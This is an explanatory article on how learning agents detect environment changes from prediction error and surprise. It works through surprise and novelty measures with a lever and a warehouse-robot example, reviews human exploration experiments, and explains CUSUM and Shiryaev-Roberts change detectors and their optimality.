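# How learning agents detect changes in their environment from prediction error and surprise

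## What does it mean for an agent's environment to change?

A learning agent is a program or machine that acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour. Much of what it learns consists of expectations, such as which route is quickest or which advertisement gets clicks. When the environment stops working as it did when the agent formed these expectations, they begin to fail, and the failures are often the agent's only evidence of the change. But expectations also fail in an unchanged environment, because most outcomes are partly random. Change detection is the problem of telling whether the environment has changed or the failures are due to chance, soon enough for the answer to be useful.

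Statistical methods for detecting change are old. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, count the control charts of industrial quality control among the earliest. A learning agent's own actions determine what it observes, a complication that a factory inspector mostly avoids.

### The agent and its predictions

The standard description of an agent and its environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and reward. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number for how good the outcome was. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and the goal of learning is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over the long run. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities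 of each next state, given the current state and action.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) follows the textbook convention of describing the environment's entire response to the agent with one distribution, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

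Suppose a warehouse robot moves over a grid of floor cells. Its state is the cell it stands in, and one of its actions is "forward". Its wheels sometimes slip, so "forward" moves it one cell 95% of the time and leaves it in place the other 5%. These probabilities are part of the dynamics. The robot earns a reward for each parcel it brings to the loading dock.

Real agents often can't observe the full state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many different places. The agent must use this observation and earlier ones to work out where it probably is.

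An agent can learn a policy without predicting next states, but many agents also learn a world model. At its core, a world model predicts the state that results from taking an action in the current state (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, *Agentic World Modeling*, 2026). *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines the term by function rather than architecture, and allows the model to predict pixels, an internal summary of the situation, or rewards. By that definition, a table in which the robot counts how often each action led to each cell is a world model, and so is a large neural network trained on video. The same survey warns that realistic-looking video does not show that a model has captured the effects of a robot's actions. This matters for change detection because the question is usually whether actions still have the same effects.

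In Murphy's account, the agent first predicts its next state from its present state and chosen action, then corrects that prediction using what it observes. The prediction error is the difference between the prediction and the observation. For the robot's position, this can be measured as a distance in cells. When predictions are probabilities, there are several formal measures of surprise, and they disagree in ways that matter.

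An agent can make prediction errors even when its model is correct. For example, a robot that slips one time in twenty will be wrong that often when it expects to move forward, even if its model has the slip rate exactly right. Early in learning, many errors also occur because the agent hasn't yet learned enough to predict well. The sign of a change is a rise in error, larger than chance would explain, in situations the agent had learned to predict well.

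### Which changes alter the rules

Researchers have used terms such as "distributional shift" for quite different things. Wibowo and colleagues try to clear this up by splitting a single step of interaction into the mechanisms that produce it. For example, one mechanism turns the state into an observation, another turns the state and action into the next state, and another produces the reward. In their account, a shift occurs when one of these mechanisms changes, not merely when the data look different.

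The first kind of change is in the dynamics, the probabilities of where an action leads from a given state. For example, after someone polishes the warehouse floor, "forward" fails half the time in the same cell where it used to have different odds. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this also changes which states the agent visits, because the same behaviour now leads to different places.

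Rewards can change while the environment's dynamics stay the same. Suppose the warehouse starts rewarding deliveries to the north dock instead of the south dock. The robot's wheels still grip as before, so if it keeps its old policy, it will travel through the same cells but receive less reward. A world model that predicts only next states would show no extra error, however long the robot continued, so an agent has to predict rewards to detect this kind of change.

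An agent's observations can also change while the rest of its environment stays the same. If new lighting is installed, or a technician mounts the robot's camera upside down, the robot's prediction errors may be enormous. But the floor plan and the rewards haven't changed, so what the robot knows about them is still good if it can learn to read its camera again. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "novelties" for sudden changes in both visual properties and state transitions. Using one term for both is reasonable when the purpose is to protect a deployed agent from anything unexpected, but it is less helpful to an agent deciding what to relearn.

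Finally, the agent's data can change because the agent itself has changed. As its policy improves, the robot starts taking a short cut through an aisle it used to avoid. Its data now includes many unfamiliar cells, and its model makes more mistakes because it was trained on little data from that aisle, even though nothing outside the robot has changed. Wibowo and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of a shift. They also describe obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent sees something different at each step, but there has been no shift because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles begin to move at random, or two cells at a time, the dynamics have changed.

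Of these, only a change in the dynamics or the rewards alters the rules of the task, meaning what actions lead to and how they are rewarded. Wibowo and colleagues use a broader definition that also counts as a full shift any change in the camera, in where episodes start, or in the hardware that runs the policy. Their definition suits tests of whether a method is robust, but the narrower one is more useful for an agent checking whether its knowledge of consequences has become false.

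The agent cannot directly observe which mechanism changed, and sometimes it cannot tell that any did. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left side with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Afterwards it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70 per cent of the time in both situations, so it can detect the changes only by moving and seeing the picture move the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of inferring from the data which mechanism changed.

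There is also a reasonable argument that the environment never changes. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes two views. In the first, the dynamics and rewards depend on time. In the second, the underlying world is fixed, and apparent change comes from something the agent does not observe. The two are formally interchangeable, because adding time to the state turns time-varying dynamics into fixed dynamics over a larger state. In the paper's example of a taxi-driving agent, traffic and demand differ between the morning rush and lunchtime. An agent with a clock and enough experience of each hour can treat these differences as part of a stable world, but without a clock it has to infer from its errors that the morning rush is over. Other agents can also make the world seem to change, because when they learn and alter their behaviour, the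 likely results of any one agent's actions change even though the physics does not. Whether the environment has changed therefore depends partly on what the agent's state includes.

### Sudden changes and slow drift

Some changes happen abruptly, between one step and the next, and others happen gradually. Khetarpal and colleagues define both. In gradual drift, the difference between the rule at time t and the rule at time t′ stays below some constant multiplied by the time between them, which limits how fast the rule can change. In abrupt change, the rule is one fixed function until a certain moment, then another fixed function until the next such moment, and so on.

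An environment that changes abruptly is piecewise-stationary, and the time steps at which it switches to a new rule are its change-points. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) defines this precisely for episodic tasks. Every reward and transition probability stays the same between consecutive change-points, and at least one of them changes at each change-point. A change may therefore affect only one action in one state, and an agent that never takes that action in that state has no prediction errors to learn from.

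Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019) give an everyday example in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*. A friend walks from her office every day to meet you at a coffee shop. Her arrival time varies with traffic and workload, but the average is stable. Then a new bridge opens, she no longer needs a detour, and her average arrival time suddenly becomes earlier. You could tell from her arrival times alone that something had changed, but a single early arrival wouldn't be enough, since she has been early before.

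Drift is hard to signal with an alarm. If the robot's wheels wear down a little every day, the old rule doesn't end at any particular step, so there is no right moment to announce a change. The piecewise-stationary model may still be useful. Gerogiannis and colleagues cite recent work on bandits, simplified tasks in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. In that work, methods built for abrupt changes also coped with drift and outperformed methods tuned for it.

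*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) makes two further distinctions. The first is whether old rules come back. If they do, records that had become misleading are useful again. The second is whether a change is announced, for example by a new instruction, or shows up only in failed predictions or in consequences that arrive much later. Unannounced changes are harder to detect, because a clear announcement leaves the agent little to work out.

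### False alarms and detection delay

An agent that watches for change needs a rule for deciding when to declare one. The rule can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or it can detect a real change late. The number of steps between the change and the alarm is the detection delay. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) adds the missed detection, where no alarm ever follows the change.

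Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. They generate a stream of random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then raise the average to 0.1 from the 500th number on. The shift is invisible on a plot, but a detector can find it by keeping a running score of the evidence for a change and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 numbers after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change much sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at the 112th number.

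When outcomes are partly random, detecting changes sooner means raising more false alarms. A stable environment can by chance produce the same runs of outcomes as a changed one, only less often. To detect a change sooner, the agent has to respond to shorter or weaker runs, which are more likely to occur by chance. Without randomness, this tradeoff disappears. For example, if a door always opens under the old rule, one failure to open proves that the rule no longer holds.

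Once a detector makes full use of its evidence, it can detect changes sooner only by raising more false alarms. Fixing a badly designed detector can reduce both delay and false alarms, and so can giving the agent better data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes detectors that react too hastily as "trigger-happy", and notes that trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays. The usual compromise is to cap the rate of false alarms and then make the delay as short as the cap allows.

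The right cap depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When a change goes undetected, the agent keeps acting on beliefs that are now false, and Zollicoffer and colleagues observe that its performance can fall dramatically. A record of past successes can make this worse. Run and Ding point out that the best course of action before the rewards switched can become actively misleading afterwards, especially for an agent trained to imitate what worked before.

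A false alarm makes an agent discard correct knowledge and learn it again. In *DARLING*, any alarm resets the learning algorithm and all the histories kept for detection. A detector can also be too cautious. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER, an earlier algorithm of the same family, would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes in their simplest experimental settings before its detector could fire. Some methods avoid alarms altogether and continually reduce the weight of old data, which has its own drawbacks.

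### A lever that stops paying

In a simple example, an agent has pulled a lever 20 times and received a reward 18 times. On the next pull, it receives no reward. Has the lever changed?

This is a bandit with a single arm. It has only one state and therefore no dynamics, so only the probability of a reward can change. One failure is weak evidence of a change. The lever failed twice in the first 20 pulls, so an agent that declared a change at every failure would have declared two, probably both false.

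If the lever then fails five times in a row, most people would suspect that it was broken, because a lever that works about nine times in ten seldom does that. How strongly they should suspect it depends on several things. The lever may never have been that reliable, since 18 successes in 20 tries is also an ordinary result for a lever that works eight times in ten, and such a lever has losing streaks more often. It also matters how often levers change. If they almost never do, bad luck may still be the better explanation. Finally, it matters how a changed lever would behave, because five straight failures are what a dead lever produces but would be a strange result from one that had slipped from nine in ten to seven in ten.

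Waiting for a fifth failure in a row also has drawbacks. If the lever has stopped working, the agent wastes five pulls. If the lever now succeeds half the time, a run of five failures may take dozens of pulls to occur, and the agent will be slow to detect a change that counting successes would have revealed earlier. An agent that stops after the second or third failure saves those pulls, but it also stops collecting the only evidence that could show whether the lever had changed.

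## How is surprise measured, and how does it differ from novelty?

The lever has paid out 18 times in 20 pulls and has just failed. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 ways to measure how surprising that failure is, all variants of ten basic measures. Several of the ten have two versions, one that allows for the possibility that the environment has just changed and one that ignores it.

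The taxonomy sorts the 18 definitions into four classes by what they measure. Prediction surprise measures how wrong a prediction was, or how improbable the observation was. Change-point detection surprise measures how strongly the observation suggests that the environment has changed. Confidence-corrected surprise also accounts for how sure the agent was beforehand. Information gain surprise measures how much the observation changed the agent's beliefs.

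Calculating a value for each class in the lever example requires the agent's belief about how often the lever pays out. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform, or flat, prior, which treats every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 18 successes and 2 failures, Bayes' rule turns this prior into the distribution Beta(19,3), where each number is one more than the count of successes or failures. The average payout rate under this belief is 19/22, about 86%, so the agent gives a failure on the next pull a probability of 3/22, about 14%. After that failure, the belief becomes Beta(19,4).

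### Prediction errors and improbable events

The simplest measures compare the observation y with a single predicted value ŷ. The absolute error is |y − ŷ| and the squared error is (y − ŷ)². If a payout counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the agent predicts 0.86, so the failure gives an absolute error of 0.86 and a squared error of 0.75.

Neither error depends on how variable the outcome normally is. Suppose two warehouse robots each take a minute on average to reach the loading dock, but one typically varies by 2 seconds and the other by 30. A 10-second delay is the same error for both, but it is a sign that something is wrong only for the first robot.

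Shannon surprise deals with this by using p(y), the probability the agent had assigned to the observation y before seeing it. The surprise is −ln p(y), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. An event the agent was certain of scores 0, and less probable events score higher. The lever's failure scores ln(22/3), about 1.99 nats, while another success would have scored 0.15.

An agent can observe an event with high Shannon surprise and learn nothing from it. If a robot already knows that its wheels slip 5% of the time, each slip still has a surprise of ln 20, or about 3 nats, which is higher than the surprise of the lever's failure.

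The score also depends on what the agent was trying to predict. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, give the example of a driver who parks next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. That exact event is very unlikely, but it doesn't surprise the driver, who had no expectation about the neighbouring car. They conclude that a measure based purely on likelihood can't capture surprise. I think a defender of Shannon surprise could fairly reply that the driver was only predicting whether there would be a free space, and there was one.

 

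Lottery numbers raise the same issue. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) discusses an example from the theorist Palm, in which a draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 astonishes people and a draw of 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41 does not, though both are equally probable. According to Palm, people respond to the probability of getting any draw that can be described so simply, which is low because very few draws can be. For an agent that predicts every pixel of a camera image, almost every image is as improbable as the green BMW.

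### How far a belief moves

Bayesian surprise measures the change in the agent's belief. It uses the KL divergence, which for two distributions q and p over the payout rate θ is

D(q‖p) = ∫ q(θ) ln[q(θ)/p(θ)] dθ.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. For the lever, the divergence of the new belief, Beta(19,4), from the old one, Beta(19,3), is about 0.13 nats.

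The order of the two beliefs affects the result, and publications use different orders. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* puts the new belief first, as here. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the old one first, which gives 0.15 for the same failure.

A rare event that the agent foresaw has high Shannon surprise but low Bayesian surprise. If the robot knows its slip rate exactly, a slip can't change its belief about that rate, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) defines an observation as surprising only if it substantially changes the observer's beliefs, however rare it is. An unforeseen event can also have low Bayesian surprise. Barto and colleagues describe an observer with two models of the world, both of which make some observation very improbable. The observation has high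 Shannon surprise, but its Bayesian surprise is small because it does little to help the observer choose between the models.

According to *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, some researchers call this quantity "model updating" and reserve "surprise" for Shannon's measure. The two are also associated with different signals in brain recordings.

Bayesian surprise alone would be a poor way to detect change. The first pull of an unknown lever scores 0.19 nats whether it pays or not, which is more than the failure after 20 pulls, because the agent knew so little about the lever. By contrast, suppose an experienced agent has pulled the lever 218 times with 29 failures, so that it again gives the next failure a probability of 3/22. One more failure then scores only 0.014 nats. If the lever had just broken, the first failures would produce very little Bayesian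 surprise.

### Comparing the old belief with a fresh start

Bayes factor surprise asks directly about change. It is the probability of the observation if the environment has just been reset, divided by its probability under the agent's current belief:

p(y; prior) / p(y; current belief).

An agent with a uniform prior gives a freshly reset lever a 0.5 chance of failing, while its current belief gives the lever a 3/22 chance. A failure therefore scores 0.5/(3/22), or about 3.67, which is how many times more probable it is after a reset than under the current belief. A success scores 0.58, which counts slightly against a reset. To convert these ratios into probabilities of change, the agent must also assume how often changes happen. The same assumption determines how strongly this kind of surprise should speed up learning.

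A rare but foreseen event can also score high on this measure. If every slip rate is equally likely on a changed floor, the robot's ordinary slip scores 0.5/0.05, or 10. This high score is reasonable because the wheels would, on average, slip more often on a changed floor.

Faraji and colleagues proposed confidence-corrected surprise as a measure that rises with the agent's commitment to its belief. In their example, coworkers are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. One strongly favours the first candidate, and another has no idea and little interest. Both give the second candidate a probability of 0.25, so if that candidate wins, their Shannon surprise is the same. Faraji and colleagues argue that the committed coworker should be more surprised.

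Their formula is the KL divergence D(current belief‖newcomer's belief), where the newcomer began with a flat belief and has seen only the latest observation. After one failure, the newcomer's belief about the lever is Beta(1,2), and the divergence is about 2.75 nats. If the agent assumes the environment is fixed, the divergence equals the Shannon surprise (1.99), plus the Bayesian surprise with the old belief first (0.15), plus the agent's commitment (1.30), minus a term that doesn't depend on the current belief (0.69). Commitment is negative entropy, which is higher when the belief is concentrated on a narrow range of payout rates.

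The agent can compute this measure before updating its belief, a practical advantage over Bayesian surprise, which requires the update first. However, the score for ordinary events also rises with experience. A success scores 0.75 after 20 pulls and 1.81 after 218, so a fixed alarm threshold would gradually become too sensitive.

| Measure | Failure after 20 pulls | Success after 20 pulls | Failure after 218 pulls |
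|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Squared error | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Shannon surprise (nats) | 1.99 | 0.15 | 1.99 |
| Bayes factor surprise (ratio) | 3.67 | 0.58 | 3.67 |
| Bayesian surprise, new belief first (nats) | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise (nats) | 2.75 | 0.75 | 3.67 |

The two values of 3.67 in the last column match by coincidence. With more experience at the same failure rate, the first four measures stay the same, Bayesian surprise falls and confidence-corrected surprise rises.

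### When two measures can't be told apart

Some of these differences disappear in particular settings. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one is always a strictly increasing function of the other. Such measures rank every observation in the same order, so no experiment can show that, say, people's pupils respond to one and not the other.

When the observation is a single number, absolute and squared error rank observations in the same order. Squared error also ranks them in the same order as Shannon surprise if the predictions follow a bell curve of constant width. The two robots had different spreads, so an error in seconds wasn't enough to compare their surprise. Bayesian surprise can't be calculated from Shannon surprise alone, because it requires the agent's full belief, which an agent that produces only a single probability for each outcome doesn't have.

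The most important case for change detection is a flat prior. If the agent thinks every observation is equally likely after a reset, the numerator of the Bayes factor ratio is constant, so the ratio, like Shannon surprise, rises as the observation becomes less probable under the current belief. The lever is an example, since it is equally likely to pay or fail after a reset. Its Bayes factor of 3.67 is half of e^1.99, where 1.99 is the Shannon surprise.

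With a different prior, a failure can have a higher Shannon surprise and still be evidence against a reset. Suppose the agent knows from other levers that a newly reset one pays 95% of the time on average, so it starts from the prior Beta(19,1). After the same 20 pulls, its belief is Beta(37,3), which gives a failure a probability of 3/40. The next failure has a Shannon surprise of 2.59 nats, higher than in the previous example. But its Bayes factor surprise is 0.05/0.075, or about 0.67, which is below 1 because a reset lever would be less likely to fail than this one.

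Liakoni and colleagues point out that earlier experiments linking surprise to pupil size and brain signals used uninformative priors, and so couldn't show whether Bayes factor surprise or Shannon surprise was involved. They propose a test in which people predict numbers whose average occasionally jumps, with new averages clustering around zero. If two observations miss the prediction by the same amount, one towards zero and the other away from it, the one nearer zero should have the higher Bayes factor surprise, because it is more likely after a jump. It should also have the lower Shannon surprise, if that calculation allows for a possible jump. The proposal came with simulations but no human data.

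### Novelty depends on memory

Barto and colleagues argue that novelty and surprise involve different processes, although people often use the terms interchangeably. An agent detects novelty by checking whether its memory contains anything like the present observation. It is surprised when an observation, even a familiar one, contradicts its prediction. Predictions also usually concern a particular time, while the agent can compare an observation with its memories whenever it needs to.

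*Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of surprise without novelty and novelty without surprise. A car door that turns out to be locked just after its owner thought they had unlocked it is surprising but not novel, since locked car doors are familiar but the owner expected an unlocked one. If you know that someone is collecting your fridge for repair, the kitchen without it is a new sight but not an unexpected one.

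Xu and colleagues define the novelty of a state as the negative logarithm of how frequently it has occurred. In their experiment, which had 11 states, the formula was

novelty(s) = −ln[(visits to s + 1) / (total visits + 11)].

The added numbers make all states equally novel at the start. A state visited 5 times in 5 steps has a novelty of 0.98, and one visited 5 times in 500 steps has a novelty of 4.44. The formula resembles Shannon surprise, but its probability doesn't depend on what the agent has just done. Surprise depends on how probable the transition to this state was, given the previous state and action.

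Barto and colleagues object to treating low frequency as novelty. Something that happened once, long ago, may be rare but vividly remembered, so it would seem familiar if it happened again. Xu and colleagues accept that their quantity might be better called "relative novelty" or "rareness". Whatever the name, an agent that relies on counts of how often each state has occurred will be slow to detect when familiar states start following one another in a new order.

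### An experiment with swapped states

Xu and colleagues built a task around this kind of change. Participants saw an image with four grey disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another image. The images were the states and the disks were the actions. Besides the goal, there were ten states, of which seven formed a path to the goal and three were traps whose only exit led back to the start of the path. At each state on the path, one disk led onward, two led to traps and one left the participant in place. Participants had seen all the images beforehand but had not seen how they were connected.

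Each participant had to reach the goal ten times. The first search took 118 clicks on average, although clicking at random would have taken about 10,000. Within the next few episodes, participants needed fewer than 20. After the fifth episode, the researchers swapped two of the states on the path without telling them. The next search took 68 clicks on average, significantly fewer than the first. Participants kept choosing the right disks at the unchanged states and quickly learned new ones at the swapped states.

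To explain this behaviour, the researchers built a model called SurNoR, for Surprise-Novelty-Reward. It keeps a world model that estimates where each action leads, and uses it to compute the Bayes factor surprise of every transition. It also learns two values for each action, one for the reward the action should eventually bring and one for the novelty. Novelty therefore attracts the simulated participant much as a reward would. Surprise instead raises the learning rate, which is how much weight the model gives new experience when it revises its estimates.

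SurNoR fitted the participants' choices better than 12 alternatives, including one that chose at random. In the first episode, models with novelty-driven exploration did better than models whose exploration was driven by uncertain outcomes or optimistic starting values. After the swap, models with a constant learning rate could not account for how quickly people adapted. In the fitted model, the learning rate for action values was 0.06 after an expected transition and more than eight times that after a highly surprising one. The fit also suggested that people chose mostly by learned habit and used their world model mainly to detect surprising events, and only rarely to plan.

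Recordings of brain activity also suggested that novelty and surprise are distinct. Novelty began to correlate with the signal about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, and surprise after about 300 milliseconds.

The sample was very small. Of the 14 people who took part, two quit, and the analysis covered the remaining 12, all aged 20 to 26. Two of these had recordings too noisy for the brain analysis. One comparison of choices at a swapped state used only eight people, because the other four didn't reach that state in the first episode after the swap. Xu and colleagues checked whether 12 participants were enough to distinguish the models by simulating groups of 12 with SurNoR and confirming that their method identified SurNoR as the source. This is reassuring about the statistics, but it can't show that these 12 people were typical or that the true explanation was among the models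 tested.

Seeking novelty led towards the goal in this task because participants fell into the traps so often that the traps soon stopped being novel. This limits how far the finding generalises, and the researchers don't claim that novelty always drives exploration. The result also isn't evidence for Bayes factor surprise over Shannon surprise, because SurNoR assumes a flat prior over next states, which makes the two indistinguishable.

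Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, to test novelty-seeking where it could be a hindrance. They recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. The environment had 61 states, 50 of which formed a region where most actions led to a random next state. This randomness is a version of the pure noise known to trap curious artificial agents. The environment also had three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each participant could reach only one.

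Participants who had found the 2-franc goal kept searching the random region through the remaining episodes, with no sign of giving up. Some who had found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the region, although they already had the best reward. Most participants could draw much of the route to the goal afterwards, so a failure to learn the layout doesn't explain the detours. A model driven by novelty fitted their choices better than models driven by Shannon surprise or information gain, and better than a model with none of these drives.

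The result supports the earlier finding on exploration with a sample almost five times as large, though several researchers worked on both studies. The novelty-seeking model had 27 adjustable parameters, and its creators describe it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think. The rules of this environment stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether surprise speeds up relearning after a change.

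## How long must an agent wait before it can call a change?

A surprise measure scores one observation at a time. The simplest way to detect a change from these scores is to set a threshold and declare a change as soon as a single score exceeds it.

Suppose the warehouse robot times each trip to the loading dock and records how many standard deviations slower than usual the trip was. On the old floor, these numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After someone polishes the floor, the mean rises to 1 and the variance stays the same. If the robot can tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 trips, it must signal a change only when a trip's number exceeds a threshold of 3.72. On the polished floor, only about one trip in 300 is that slow, so the robot needs about 300 trips on average to notice the change. A threshold of 3 cuts the wait to 44 trips but produces a false alarm every 740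 trips.

This rule is a version of the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, and it works well for large changes. If the polish had slowed the robot by three standard deviations, the threshold of 3.72 would have detected the change in about four trips. Xie and colleagues report that, among detectors with the same false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart has the best chance of detecting a change on the step when it happens. But it uses only the latest observation. Ten trips that average one standard deviation slow are strong evidence of a change even if no single trip looks odd, because fewer than one set of ten in 1,000 would be that slow on the old floor.

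### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a detector that keeps this evidence, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It needs two probability distributions, f₀ for observations under the old rule and f₁ for observations under the new one. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive it from the log-likelihood ratio of each observation x:

ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)].

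This is the Shannon surprise of x under the old rule minus its surprise under the new rule. For the robot's two bell curves, it simplifies to ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5. A trip slower than the midpoint between the old and new averages is therefore evidence for a change, and a faster one is evidence against it.

The average of ℓ(x) is −D(f₀‖f₁) before the change, which is negative, and D(f₁‖f₀) after it, which is positive, where D is the KL divergence. Both divergences are 0.5 in this example, so the running total Sₙ = ℓ(x₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ) falls on average by 0.5 per trip before the change and rises by the same amount after it.

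The robot can't simply wait for this total to become large. After 1,000 ordinary trips it would be near −500, and it would need about 1,000 trips on the polished floor just to get back to zero. CUSUM instead measures how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. The agent can compute this from one remembered number:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. Here is a made-up run of ten trips, with the change between trips 5 and 6:

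| Trip | Slowness x | ℓ(x) = x − 0.5 | CUSUM W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off on trip 10, the fifth trip on the polished floor, although no single trip was more than 2.1 standard deviations slow. Trip 3 was slow by chance, but two ordinary trips brought the sum back to zero. The sum can also be used to estimate when the change happened. It was last at zero after trip 5, so trip 6 was most likely the first after the change.

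CUSUM looks for the single starting point that makes the strongest case for a change. The Shiryaev-Roberts detector adds up the cases for all possible starting points. For each one, it multiplies the ratios f₁(x)/f₀(x) of all observations from that point on, and its statistic Rₙ is the sum of these products. This also has a simple recursion:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ), starting from R₀ = 0.

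On the robot's ten trips, R is 0.8, 0.5, 3.7, 2.3 and 2.2 before the change, then 9.7, 13.1, 69.7, 63.9 and 176.5 after it.

Veeravalli and Banerjee obtain this statistic from a Bayesian detector due to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, which assumes a constant hazard rate and computes the probability that the change has already happened. Letting the hazard rate shrink to zero gives Shiryaev-Roberts. (Other Bayesian methods go further and track a probability for every possible run length.)

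An agent can also use a moving average that gives more weight to recent errors. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) cites earlier work which found that, even after optimisation, this method's expected delay was 23% longer than that of CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts for a shift in the mean of normally distributed data.

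### Which detector is quickest?

The usual measure of false alarms is the average number of steps until one occurs in an environment that never changes. A CUSUM threshold of b guarantees an average of at least e^b steps, and a Shiryaev-Roberts threshold of B guarantees at least B. The threshold of 3 in the robot's example therefore guarantees an average of only about 20 trips, although the true average is nearly 120.

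Quickest change detection is the problem of minimizing the delay in detecting a change while keeping the average time to a false alarm at or above a chosen number γ. In general, no single detector is fastest for every change-point, so theorists compare detectors by their worst-case delay, which they have defined in two ways.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, took the pessimistic approach. Lorden's measure assumes that the change comes at the worst possible time and after the least helpful possible observations:

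sup over n of ess sup Eₙ[(τ − n)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁].

τ is the time of the alarm, n is the time of the change, and Eₙ is the average when the change comes at n. The "ess sup" takes the worst case over histories before the change, ignoring those with probability zero, and the plus sign counts an early alarm as zero delay. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero, because any other leaves it closer to the alarm threshold.

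Page designed CUSUM as a practical tool, without proving it optimal. Lorden proved that it is asymptotically optimal by this measure, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it is exactly optimal.

*Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) uses a milder measure of delay, sup over n of Eₙ[τ − n | τ ≥ n]. It still takes the worst case over change times, but it averages over the histories that led to no earlier alarm. Pollak showed that the Shiryaev-Roberts detector, started from a random value instead of zero, has a delay that exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer.

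According to Moustakides and colleagues, the right measure depends on what causes the change. Lorden's measure suits a cause that can react to the observations, such as a competitor who watches the robot and picks the worst moment to block an aisle, while Pollak's suits one that does not depend on them, such as a cleaning schedule.

Pollak's problem remained open in general for any fixed false-alarm level until Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, characterised the exact optimum. The best detector resembles Shiryaev-Roberts, but the amount it adds at each step and its threshold can both vary over time. In one of Tajer's examples, the probability of a 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the detector may raise a false alarm every two steps on average. The best delay is 1.5 steps, against 2 for any Shiryaev-Roberts detector with a constant threshold, whatever its starting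 value. (Tajer counts an alarm on the first changed observation as a delay of one step.)

Few agents could tolerate one false alarm every ten steps. At that rate, with bell-curve data, Tajer's numerical advantage over the best-tuned Shiryaev-Roberts detector was never more than about 2%, so an agent loses very little by using a classical detector.

### The price of fewer false alarms

When false alarms are rare, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is approximately

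delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀),

by either Lorden's or Pollak's measure. CUSUM shows where both parts of the formula come from. In an unchanged environment the sum tends to fall, and a chance climb to height b has a probability of roughly e^−b. The threshold therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of γ. After a change, the sum climbs by D(f₁‖f₀) per step on average, so it needs about b/D(f₁‖f₀) steps to reach the threshold.

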